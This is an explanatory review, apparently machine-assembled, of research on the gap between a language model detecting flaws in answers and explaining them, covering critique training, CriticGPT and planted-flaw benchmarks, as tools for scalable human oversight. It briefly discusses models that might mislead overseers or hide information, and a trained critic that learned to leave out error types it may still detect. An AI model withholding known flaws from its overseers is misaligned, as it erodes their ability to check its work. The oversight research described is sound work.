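# Whether critique training and elicitation close the gap between detecting and explaining flaws

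## Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Given a question and an answer, a large language model can give a verdict on whether the answer is right or wrong, or it can write a critique describing a specific flaw in the answer. On some tasks, a model identifies bad answers more reliably than it can explain what is wrong with them. Researchers at OpenAI measured this difference in 2022 and called it the CD gap, for critique and discrimination. It is also called the detection–critique gap. Researchers have since tried to narrow it with new training and prompting methods, largely in the hope that models can help people check work they cannot easily check alone.

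*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the separate abilities with a short story about a king. The narrator describes a quiet ruler who gives no orders and does the work himself, then ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", which places the story in the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarize the story's setting, and the summary describes a medieval kingdom without mentioning the game.

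| Task | Input | Output in the Minecraft case |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Story and question | A summary that places the story in a medieval kingdom |
| Verdict | Story, question and answer | Yes, the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | Story, question and answer | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judging the critique | All of these, plus the critique | Yes, the critique is valid and helpful |
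| Refinement | All of these, plus the critique | A summary that places the story in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft |

The answer is the text being judged, here the summary. A discriminator is a model that scores whether an answer is flawed, without giving a reason. A critic is a model trained or prompted to write critiques. A refinement is a new answer written in response to a critique. Here it adds the name of the game and changes almost nothing else.

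A reader given only the "yes" would have to reread the story to find the flaw. With the critique, they would only need to look for signs of a video game, and there is one in the last line. Saunders and colleagues asked their labelers, the paid contractors who wrote the training examples, for critiques that could be checked this way. Each critique was supposed to raise a single issue and avoid broad complaints such as "This answer could be better".

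For the verdict the researchers usually worked with a probability rather than a single word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and took the share that fell to "Yes":

critiqueability score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

The helpfulness score is the same fraction, computed for the question of whether a given critique is valid and useful. The researchers needed both scores because they made the critic write something even about a perfect answer. The first score can be used to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the second to sort good critiques from bad ones.

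In one of the paper's randomly chosen samples, a summary about a US secretary of state's views on human rights misspelled "principles" as "principals". The discriminator gave the summary a score of 0.510, near the midpoint. The critic produced five critiques, all about that word. Three gave the correct spelling, with helpfulness scores between 0.584 and 0.730, and the human label for each was "helpful". The other two identified the right word but explained the error incorrectly, proposing to add an "l" or an "a". They scored 0.127 and 0.151, and the human label for both was "not helpful".

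The other sample was a summary of measures against the coronavirus in Los Angeles, with a critiqueability score of 0.878. One critique, "This is inaccurate and should be omitted", offered little more than a verdict and didn't specify what "this" was. A human labeler rejected it. The labeled critiques also included one that was accepted, which pointed out that the article never claims a Navy ship was moving people away from coronavirus hotspots.

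### Why a model might detect more than it can explain

Saunders and colleagues observe that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but struggle to say why a certain photo of a cat is not a photo of a dog. The judgement is usually correct, but it may rest on many weak cues, none of which would persuade anybody alone. The researchers expected a similar gap wherever a judgement depends on heuristic or statistical arguments, which can be right most of the time and still be hard to justify. They were unsure that the gap would close completely even for mathematical proofs, where the reasons ought to be explicit.

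A verdict is also easier to get right by chance than an explanation. If half the answers in a test contain flaws, a coin toss will get about half the verdicts right, but it won't produce an explanation like the sentence about the Navy ship.

The discriminator may also have no explanation to give. Saunders and colleagues note that it might recognise a particular labeler's writing style and guess that this person's answers tend to be worse. Such a discriminator would score well on a test without locating a flaw in any answer. A better critic could not supply an explanation, because there is none, so a gap that arises this way is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. Alternatively, the model may be able to state the flaw but not do so. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short public summary of the same research, leaves both possibilities open when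 it describes problems that models "can't or don't articulate".

An ordinary difference in ability could produce the same pattern. Suppose one model writes and judges answers while a separate, weaker model writes the critiques. The critic might then miss flaws simply because it is weaker. To avoid this, Saunders and colleagues trained one model jointly on all the tasks. They collected the human examples in rounds, first for answering, then for verdicts, critiques and refinements of the model's own answers, and finally for judging the model's critiques. After each round they trained a model on everything gathered so far. They expected that any mistake the answering model "knows about" would then also be available to the critic, since the two are the same model. ("Know" is a loose word here. It means roughly that the model contains information from which training could extract a correct judgement.)

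The training format linked the two tasks even more closely. Each training example contained the passage, question and answer, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether there were any critiques, its answer, and the critique itself. Poor critiques therefore can't be explained by the two tasks having been trained on separate examples, but the model may still draw on different information when it writes the critique than when it chooses the word "yes".

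### Why overseers need the reason

The original motive was that much of model training depends on people judging outputs, and people miss errors. If evaluators miss a certain kind of error, a model can learn to produce answers that look good to them but contain that error. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. One proposed remedy is to have a second model assist the evaluator.

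Critiques help an overseer because checking a flaw that someone has pointed out takes less effort than finding it. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a model that has written an entire code base. Most reviewers could not find every subtle bug in it, but if somebody points to a particular line and an input on which that line does the wrong thing, a programmer can check. A discriminator's score of 0.9 gives the programmer nothing to check. Acting on the score requires trusting the system that produced it, and the overseer is still trying to find out whether to trust such systems.

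Saunders and colleagues discuss why developers do not simply train on the discriminator's scores if it is the better judge. In an appendix they label "highly speculative", they answer that the discriminator itself learned from human labels.

If people systematically overlook a flaw, their labels omit it too, and a discriminator trained on those labels may learn to favour misleading answers. The appendix gives the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has yet discovered. No labeler could mark code as containing it, but a critic might still describe it, and a person who read the description might be able to confirm it.

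However, checking is not always easier. Saunders and colleagues concede that an answer about how to solve climate change may raise hard economic questions, which require predictions about the climate. Leike similarly accepts that proving a bug exists in code may take a complicated test case, which also needs checking, perhaps with another assistant.

The gap limits this approach, since an evaluator who relies on critiques won't learn about flaws the critic leaves out. OpenAI's summary called reducing the gap "an important priority", particularly for supervising models that might try to mislead people or hide information.

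In December 2022, Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2022 paper, called the gap probably the closest available measure of how well researchers can elicit latent knowledge from language models (Leike, 2022, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*). The phrase comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines a model that predicts what cameras will show. Someone could tamper with the cameras so that all looks well, and the model might contain the information that this had happened while its predicted pictures showed nothing wrong. A large gap would be a modest, measurable instance of that problem. Leike was encouraged to find the measured gap surprisingly small, but he was worried that it did not shrink as models got larger.

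Leike treated the discriminator as a fair measure of what a model knows partly because training it can adjust every part of the network, so it should find the relevant information wherever it is. In a podcast interview with Filan, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he roughly estimated that if a single neuron carried the judgement, the number of examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. He added that real networks do not work this way. The argument also depends on accurate labels and enough data, and it does not rule out the discriminator relying on shortcuts such as the labeler's writing style.

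### The training methods and two measures

Attempts to improve critics use a small set of methods. One is supervised fine-tuning, which takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further to imitate examples of the desired output. Saunders and colleagues used only this method and acknowledged that it made their model unlikely to write a critique that no human labeler would have written.

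Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples to imitate. The model produces an output, receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a test with a known result or from people. Since people cannot score every output, developers often train a reward model, which learns from a limited number of human comparisons to predict which outputs people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

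Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest, without changing the model. For the five critiques of the misspelled summary, selecting by helpfulness score would keep the correct one, which scored 0.730, and discard the two that proposed the wrong letter.

Precision is the share of a critic's reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that it reports. If an answer has four flaws and a critic makes five complaints, three of which identify separate real flaws, its precision is three fifths and its recall is three quarters. Instructions alone can shift the balance between the two, as Trębacz (2025) describes in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. When GPT-5 is told to list every possible issue in a code change, it gains recall but loses much of its precision. Telling it to report only serious bugs has the opposite effect.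 OpenAI favored precision in the code reviewer its own engineers use, accepting somewhat lower recall because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

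## How the gap is measured

A verdict is a number and a critique is a piece of text, so nobody can subtract one from the other directly. Saunders and colleagues compared them by using each to choose between answers. If a model can tell good answers from bad ones, the answer it picks out of several should be better on average than an answer taken at random. If its critiques are informative, a person who reads them should also be able to pick a better answer. The researchers measured how much each way of choosing improved the result, using three quantities:

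- G (generation) is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- D (discrimination) is the average quality of the answer that the discriminator picks out of N.
- C (critique) is the average quality of the answer that a person's ratings of the critiques pick out of N. The model writes a critique of each answer, the person rates how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the least severe flaw wins. A critique that the person finds invalid or unhelpful counts as the least severe of all.

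The detection–critique gap is D minus C. In the main results, N is 2, so the model writes two answers to each question and each method picks one.

D minus G shows whether a model can tell when its own answers are poor. It has since been studied in its own right, usually as the generation–verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates factual, computational and aesthetic versions of the gap. For example, recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it, and checking the solution to a puzzle can be easier than finding one.

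Saunders and colleagues have discriminators choose between two answers to the same question. They had two objections to a simpler accuracy test. Larger models write fewer flawed answers, so each model's discriminator would face a different mix of good and bad ones. A discriminator could also score well just by learning which questions are hard, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

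### A worked example

Suppose a model answers correctly half the time and writes two answers to each question. Both answers are right in a quarter of the pairs, and both are wrong in another quarter. The remaining half are mixed pairs, with one right answer and one wrong one. Choosing between the two answers matters only in mixed pairs.

If the discriminator picks the right answer in 80% of the mixed pairs, its overall accuracy is 25% + (50% × 80%) = 65%. If a person using the model's critiques picks the right answer in 70% of them, the overall accuracy is 60%.

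Saunders and colleagues often reported win rates instead of accuracy. A win rate is how often the picked answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. When answers can only be right or wrong, the share of wins minus the share of losses equals the difference in accuracy, so

win rate = (1 + accuracy − generator accuracy) / 2

| Way of choosing | Accuracy | Win rate |
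|---|---|---|
| No choice, one answer (G) | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Critiques (C) | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| Discriminator (D) | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| Perfect judge | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The gap is 0.05 in accuracy and 0.025 in win rate, even though the discriminator did ten percentage points better on the mixed pairs. Summaries vary in quality by degrees, so ties are rarer and the measured values can cover a wider range. Without ties, the highest possible win rate is 1 − 1/(2N), or 0.75 for two answers.

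The gap also depends on the generator's accuracy. If the model in the example were right 90% of the time, only 18% of the pairs would be mixed, and the same discriminator and critiques would produce a gap of 0.009 in win rate. A larger model could seem to have a smaller gap only because it makes fewer mistakes.

A score of 70% on mixed pairs, which contain one right and one wrong answer, can mean that the critiques named only 40% of the flaws. A reliable checker rejects every critique of the right answer, so the score depends on how often the model names the flaw in the wrong one. If it does so in 40% of the pairs and the person guesses by coin toss in the rest, the person picks correctly in 70% of them.

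### What the 2022 tests found

The researchers ran tests on summaries, which human labelers judged for quality, and on several synthetic tasks, where a program could check both the answers and the critiques.

| Task | Answer | Critique | Gap (D − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summarization | A summary of one aspect of a text | A flaw in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT | True or false values meant to satisfy every clause of a logical formula | A clause that the values do not satisfy | Positive |
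| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE | Answers to several multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer to it | Negative |

An appendix reports a negative gap on a fourth synthetic task, alphabetizing a list of words. D and C were both consistently higher than G, except where a model could not do the task at all. So the critiques helped in choosing answers even where the discriminator chose better.

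Saunders and colleagues ran the comparison on five models of increasing capability. On summarization, the larger models may have become slightly better at picking their own best answers, whether they used a discriminator or critiques, but the gap between the two methods stayed about the same, which worried Leike.

On most of the synthetic tasks the gap may have fallen as models grew, while on RACE it rose. On 3-SAT, where the gap was positive, a fall would mean that critiques were catching up with detection, but on addition critiques were already ahead, so a fall would only mean that their lead had grown. The paper concludes that the gap depends on the task and that it is unclear whether anyone can close it in general.

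### Why the number can mislead

A negative gap seems odd because it implies that a model can explain flaws it can't detect. Saunders and colleagues favor the explanation that C is measured with outside help. The discriminator must give a score, whereas the critic can propose a flaw it has little confidence in, and a human or the checking program then checks whether the flaw is real. On an addition problem, the critic can name a doubtful digit without penalty, because the checker will throw out the critique if the digit is correct. In effect, C includes a small search against the right answers, which D does not.

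To make the comparison fairer, the researchers proposed a version of C in which the model's own helpfulness score replaces the human rating. They suspected that this would bring C back below D on the synthetic tasks, but did not test it. On summarization, the model's score did about as well as the human ratings, although the results were noisy. The researchers also let people read eight critiques per answer instead of one, which raised C, but apparently not to the level of the discriminator. They expected the advantage from searching to fade in larger models, because judging whether a critique is valid is fairly simple to learn. They did not regard this advantage as purely a measurement error, since anyone who uses critiques to check a model's work will have it too.

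The discriminator can also gain an unfair advantage by relying on cues such as a labeler's writing style. The model learned to write summaries by imitating labelers, so its answers may carry traces of their styles too. In the worked example, such cues could account for all of the discriminator's ten-point lead. Saunders and colleagues expected these cues to make the gap harder to close on realistic tasks than on synthetic ones, which have no labelers.

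The human judgements of quality are also unreliable. In one experiment, labelers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labelers, working without help, found the intended flaw only 27% of the time. When labelers compared answers, they agreed about 75% of the time.

Random mistakes would mostly add noise to the results, but mistakes that labelers share could bias them. Suppose most labelers overlook a certain kind of error and the discriminator has learned to overlook it too. A critique that correctly points out the error might persuade the person rating it and lead to a different choice from the discriminator's. If the labelers who judge the final quality still overlook the error, they will count that choice as a mistake, which would make C too low and the gap too large.

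### Scoring the verdict and the explanation separately

Later studies avoid some of these problems by using answers with known flaws, which someone planted or an expert marked. Researchers can then check separately whether the model called the answer flawed and whether it named the right flaw.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets covering medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and the constructed language Lojban. One uses 191 very difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 drafted a wrong solution to each question. Experts, most with doctorates, revised the drafts so that the errors would fool a non-expert, and marked the first wrong step. Each model tested read one solution at a time, labeled it correct or flawed, and described any error it found. A Claude model then judged whether the description matched the expert's.

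| Model | Flawed solutions called flawed | Sound solutions called flawed | Expert's error named in flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 41.9% | 65.4% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 62.3% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 34.1% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 45.8% | 31.4% |

The difference between the first and last columns is large for every model, but it overstates the gap. All five models rejected many of the sound solutions, so some of their correct verdicts on flawed ones must have come from a general tendency to reject solutions. A rough correction is to assume that a model detects some of the flawed solutions and rejects the rest at the same rate as sound ones. On that assumption, GPT-4o detected about 62% of the flawed solutions and o3-mini about 92%. Both figures are still well above the share of flawed solutions in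 which the model named the error the expert identified.

The test for explanations was also stricter than the test for verdicts. When Recchia and colleagues gave a model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error, its description matched the expert's in only 74% of cases. What counts as the first error is evidently somewhat ambiguous, even to a reader who has the right answer. o3-mini's 61.8% is not so poor compared with that 74%.

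Human experts show a similar difference. On the medical questions, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get them wrong, a clinician recognised 44% of the flawed answers as flawed and gave the reference explanation for 34%. Clinicians can disagree about what is wrong with an answer, and this kind of test counts that disagreement as a failure to explain.

The verdict also differs from the one in the 2022 study, where the discriminator produced a score without writing anything. In FindTheFlaws, a model gives its verdict and explanation in the same response, so the verdict may already depend on whatever errors the model thinks it has found. A difference between the verdict and explanation scores shows that many correct verdicts came without a correct explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the model had information about the real flaw and left it out.

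### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Models can also choose the better of two answers for reasons unlike those an expert would give. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a collection of expert comparisons with written reasons and split each expert's reasons into separate points. They then asked models to choose the better answer and list five reasons. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the expert's points that the model's list covers. Each of the model's reasons can match only one point, so one vague complaint can't earn credit for several.

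In one case, a user asked for advertisements for "Tips", with a limit of 100. The expert preferred the second set of advertisements, partly because the first left out the name and ran over 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 made the same choice and gave both reasons, covering three of the expert's four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second set, so it would have received full marks if only its verdict had been scored, but it covered none of the four points. It praised the set for its emoji and for the claim in its heading that the advertisements were under 100 characters.

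Among 19 models, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but also had much lower rationale consistency. Even the best models scored only around 0.4 on this measure. The expert's list may leave out some good reasons for preferring an answer, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a model's reasons were bad. Comparing models with similar accuracy is more informative, because all of them were scored against the same lists.

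In other cases, the response may give no sign that the model noticed the flaw. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) reports a test of language models acting as judges in court cases. Counsel's material contained a planted error, but the correct record was also available. The judges adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but with an ordinary prompt they named and corrected it just 9% of the time. The paper notes that a correct ruling does not show that the model checked the record, since it may have remembered the case.

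FindTheFlaws suggests that faulty reasoning is hard to catch when it leads to a correct conclusion. In one of its tests, models had to find the mistake in such reasoning about a piece of code. The best of the five models, o3-mini, gave the expert's objection in 23.6% of cases. A human programmer did so in 26.4%, so the experts often disagreed about what was wrong. If a method relies on a person or another model to judge critiques, the judge may accept a flawed critique because its verdict is correct.

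### Planted flaws in research proposals

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) directly examines the reasons behind correct verdicts. Its benchmark contains 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. Each pair contains a description of a real experiment from a published paper and a copy with one planted flaw. In a practice example for human reviewers, the altered proposal uses the test data to choose training settings, which makes the reported accuracy too high.

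A language model wrote both versions. It first extracted the details of the experiment from the paper, then planned a flaw, then edited the proposal to introduce it. The typical proposal is about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text. Further checks by models removed pairs where the edit did not really change the experiment, where finding the flaw required the original paper, or where odd wording gave the altered version away. The researchers also dropped pairs that a group of models had solved, to keep the benchmark difficult.

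The model under test reads both designs and picks the sounder one. It then repeats the choice with the order reversed, and gets credit only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, but some models' choices depended heavily on the order. Ebadian and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of individual presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of the pairs.

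A model that picks the original in only one order might have been lucky. To check, the researchers took 8,781 such cases from 19 models. For each case, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 a description of the planted flaw and the model's answer and reasoning from the order it got right, then asked it to assign one of four labels.

| Label | What the reasoning contained | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact flaw | The altered element, the change to it, and why the change does harm | 85.5% |
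| Same element, different reason | The altered element, but a different or even opposite objection | 14.4% |
| Other valid flaw | A different real problem with the altered design | 0% |
| Not found | No real flaw in the altered design | 0.1% |

About one correct verdict in seven therefore came with the wrong reason. The share ranged from 7.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, which was grading its own reasoning, to about 26% for MiniMax M2.5. When two other models regraded a sample of 160 cases, GPT-5.2 agreed with the original grades on 149 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more lenient of the two, on 136. The overall figure does not seem to depend much on which model does the grading.

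This gap is much smaller than the one in FindTheFlaws, but the flaws are also easier to explain. The two designs differ in only one place, so a model can find the altered element by comparing them. That probably explains why the last two rows have almost no cases. The model must still explain why the change does harm, and this is where the weaker models made their mistakes. The grader also read the models' reasoning traces, so a model could get credit for a flaw it identified there but left out of its final answer. The audit excludes every pair that a model got right in both orders, and the share of wrong reasons could be different among those pairs.

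In each of these cases, the same model wrongly preferred the flawed design when given the same two designs in the other order. In one example, the altered design left failures out when calculating a win rate. The model called this a red flag in one order and praised it in the other. Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong choices and found that models often named the relevant problem but dismissed it as standard practice, or took the flawed design's greater detail as a sign of rigor. In these cases the model could describe the flaw but gave it too little weight in the verdict, which is the reverse of the usual gap.

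On 896 of the harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better when told that one design contained a planted flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. Separate written reviews of each design also helped, even without any hint that one had been altered.

Models were 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they rated proposals one at a time than when they chose between two designs directly. They rated each proposal from 0 to 100, and a pair counted as correct if the original received the higher average rating. Opus 5 was still the most accurate at 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. An overseer will usually have one proposal to check and no corrected copy, so these lower scores are probably closer to how the models would do in practice.

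Even when a flaw is planted deliberately, the right answer can be open to dispute. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, and from their judgements Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark's flaws are real and serious enough to make the altered design worse. The reviewers accepted the flaw in only 66% of the pairs that all three of the strongest models used for this comparison had failed. They often agreed that the edit changed the experiment but thought the new version was a reasonable alternative. Some of the models' apparent failures on these pairs may therefore be defensible disagreements about whether there was a flaw.

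## Critics trained on human critiques and human ratings

The most direct way to teach a model to explain flaws is to train it to imitate human critiques. Saunders and colleagues trained their 2022 models on 15,277 human critiques of topic-based summaries and 19,194 from earlier question-answering and summarization tasks. Labelers listed the flaws they found in each answer, roughly from worst to mildest, and graded each flaw "Minor", "Medium", "Major" or "Critical".

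The discriminator's labels came from the same work. An answer counted as flawed if a labeler wrote at least one critique of it, and as perfect if they wrote none. Most of the discriminator's "yes" labels therefore came with a written explanation. The discriminator still had more examples, 31,279 for summaries, because perfect answers and revised answers produced labels too.

Saunders and colleagues compared their best critic with a model built from the same starting point but trained only to follow general instructions, like OpenAI's InstructGPT. They prompted the second model with either a plain instruction or a few examples. Labelers then judged critiques of answers in which people had already found flaws. The trained critic wrote helpful critiques more often than the prompted model, but much less often than humans did. The prompted model still did surprisingly well, so some of the ability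 was there before any training in critique. The researchers did not measure the gap between detecting and explaining flaws for the prompted model, so their results don't show whether the training narrowed it.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. Labelers found flaws in over 85% of the answers from the weakest models but in under 70% of those from the strongest. When critics of each size reviewed answers from models of every size, larger critics did better on the same answers, and any given critic did worse on answers from larger models. The improvement in the critics outweighed the added difficulty of the answers.

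The training data contained more critiques of larger models' answers, which may have helped the larger critics slightly. The trend was also less consistent on the synthetic tasks. Across the same models, the gap between detecting and explaining flaws in summaries did not shrink, so critiques can evidently become more helpful without narrowing the gap if detection improves too.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later applied imitation on a larger scale, using written feedback from more than 7,000 annotators on 81,642 responses. Each piece of feedback was two to ten sentences long and began with an overall verdict, such as "mostly helpful". One model learned to imitate the feedback, and another learned to edit responses in line with it. The whole system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult open-ended requests, compared with 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Because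 that score measures the edited answers, it suggests that the feedback was useful but doesn't show how many of the flaws the feedback model could detect ended up in its feedback.

Three to five people reviewed each response, and the researchers kept feedback from the three whose overall judgements agreed most, because outliers in their early data tended to be mistaken. This rule removes careless feedback, but it could also remove the only annotator who spotted a flaw. A critic trained only by imitation would then have no example describing that flaw. Human ratings can avoid this problem, because a person may recognise a good critique that they would not have written.

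### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that reviews Python code. It quotes parts of the code and comments on each one.

In one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". Its solution checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get past the check with a similarly named directory, and suggested a function that compares the paths properly. A programmer can confirm the flaw quickly, because "/safedir_private" also begins with "/safedir". In the same review, CriticGPT criticized the code for opening files only for reading. McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated how serious the other issues were.

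The training had five main steps:

1. A contractor took code written by ChatGPT and inserted one or more subtle bugs, a process the researchers called tampering. The contractor described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code, and checked that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the code, three written by models and one assembled from their own bug descriptions. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it named the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
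4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
5. They trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the model can change in each update.

The researchers did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also twice updated the critic that contractors had to beat, so many of the bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT. Most of the training data came from tampered code, with some unaltered code mixed in.

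### Why known bugs make ratings more consistent

Without a known bug, a rater has to check every complaint in a critique, including obscure ones, and also search the code for serious problems the critique missed. Two raters who overlook different things will rank the same critiques differently. Style may also sway them. When raters have a description of a known bug, their task is much simpler because they only have to check whether the critique mentions that bug.

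McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more often on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When two raters compared the same pair of critiques, they often disagreed about which was better if the critiques were of ordinary ChatGPT code with low ratings. They agreed significantly more often when the code had an inserted bug and a description of it. The description may not account for all of the improvement, because the inserted bugs may have been easier to agree about for other reasons, such as being more severe.

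When raters disagree about which critique is better, the reward model learns from contradictory examples and gives the critic a less reliable score to aim for. The researchers suspect this is why critics trained without the tampered code did much worse, on naturally occurring bugs as well as inserted ones. However, they scored this experiment with GPT-4 instead of human raters. They also ran it only at their own training budget, so a much larger number of noisy ratings might have made up some of the difference.

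### What the training improved and what it left out

The most realistic test used bugs that ChatGPT had produced and a contractor had caught during ordinary work. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ordinary ChatGPT's in 62.7%. CriticGPT also used the reward model to search among 28 sampled critiques, so these results are not due to training alone.

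The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and found that contractors working alone made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know a particular software library. The preference for CriticGPT therefore reflects its thoroughness and breadth of knowledge as well as any skill at explaining the flaws it finds.

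To estimate the effect of training alone, the researchers compared CriticGPT without the search to ordinary ChatGPT models of several sizes. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and so did models trained as critics. Extending the trend for the ordinary models, the researchers estimated that matching CriticGPT through size alone would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute. They called this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on.

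On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. It had become more conservative, making fewer false complaints but missing more real problems. ChatGPT had also received more training overall. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with training closer to its own.

McAleese and colleagues also found that CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The way they rewarded it plausibly explains this. A critique that identified the inserted bug would usually get a good rating, while a comment about a kind of error that contractors seldom inserted was unlikely to match that bug and might look like a nitpick. Ordinary ChatGPT did better on naturally occurring bugs than CriticGPT's results on inserted ones would suggest. If training made the critic stop mentioning errors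 that it could still detect, it would have narrowed the gap between detecting and explaining flaws for some kinds of bug while widening it for others.

The training carried over to some other material. CriticGPT found real problems in ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", and most of those answers were not code. But the main tests used short code, and the researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines of a program, which they noted may be hard to locate or explain. A gap between detecting and explaining seems particularly likely for such bugs, because no single line would be wrong.

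### Bugs that the discriminator missed

An appendix to the CriticGPT paper describes an attempt to measure the gap between detecting and explaining flaws. The researchers trained discriminators on pairs of good and bad code to estimate the probability that a program was good. To make the discriminators as strong as possible, they added examples from other sources and adjusted the mixture to get the best results on tampered code held back from training.

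The training penalized confident mistakes heavily. If a discriminator gives probability p that a tampered program is good, the penalty is −log(1 − p), which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. Small discriminators were poor at telling tampered programs from untampered ones, and larger ones did steadily better.

In the 10% of cases where McAleese and colleagues' largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. More generally, the discriminator's scores did not predict the critics' performance especially well. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract "what the model knows", and left the gap to future work.

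This is a problem for the argument by Leike, who also worked on CriticGPT, that training a discriminator should find relevant information wherever it is in the network. If that were reliably true, a discriminator should rarely give a confident "good" to code with a bug that a critic of similar ability could describe. In this experiment, the discriminator did so often enough to make its score a poor upper limit on what the critic could explain.

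Several things could have given the critics an advantage:

- CriticGPT writes about four comments on a typical program when it uses the search, and only one of them has to name the bug. As in the 2022 tests, the critic loses nothing for false complaints. Still, naming a specific, subtle bug by luck is hard, so this probably explains only part of the result.
- Writing comments may help a model work through the code. Saunders and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that putting critiques into words might improve a model's own judgement for this reason.
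- The discriminator's task was to tell tampered code from untampered code, but ChatGPT's original code may have had bugs of its own. The label "untampered" is therefore not quite the same as "correct".
- The discriminators and critics had different training, unlike the jointly trained models of 2022.

The 54% figure also shows only that critics can explain bugs the discriminator misses, while the detection–critique gap depends on bugs the discriminator notices and the critic does not explain. Suppose a discriminator flags 90 of 100 tampered programs, and a critic names the bug in 5 of the 10 the discriminator misses. The table gives two possible results for the critic on the other 90.

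| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs named in the 90 flagged programs | 85 | 45 |
| Bugs named in the 10 missed programs | 5 | 5 |
| Total bugs named | 90 | 50 |
| Flagged programs whose bug the critic did not name | 5 | 45 |

The critic may name as many bugs as the discriminator detects, though not all the same ones, or it may fail to explain half of what the discriminator flags. A result of about 54% on the missed programs is consistent with both possibilities, and McAleese and colleagues do not report the figure that would distinguish them.

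The evidence also includes no measurement of the gap before and after critic training. CriticGPT wrote better critiques and named more of the inserted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did. However, it is unknown how many of the remaining bugs CriticGPT could detect but not explain, so these results don't show that the gap closed.

### Models that insert the flaws

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could take over inserting bugs, which might produce mistakes more like those models make naturally. Several later projects have tried this, mostly in mathematics, where researchers can check the final answer automatically.

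*SPC* (2025) trains a "sneaky generator" to replace a correct step in a solution with a wrong one, so that a critic can practice finding the error. A contractor who inserts a bug can say what it is, but the generator may write a correct step by mistake. To check, *SPC* has another model complete the solution many times from the original step and many times from the altered one. It uses the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. This rule selects serious errors, so the critic may get little practice on milder ones.

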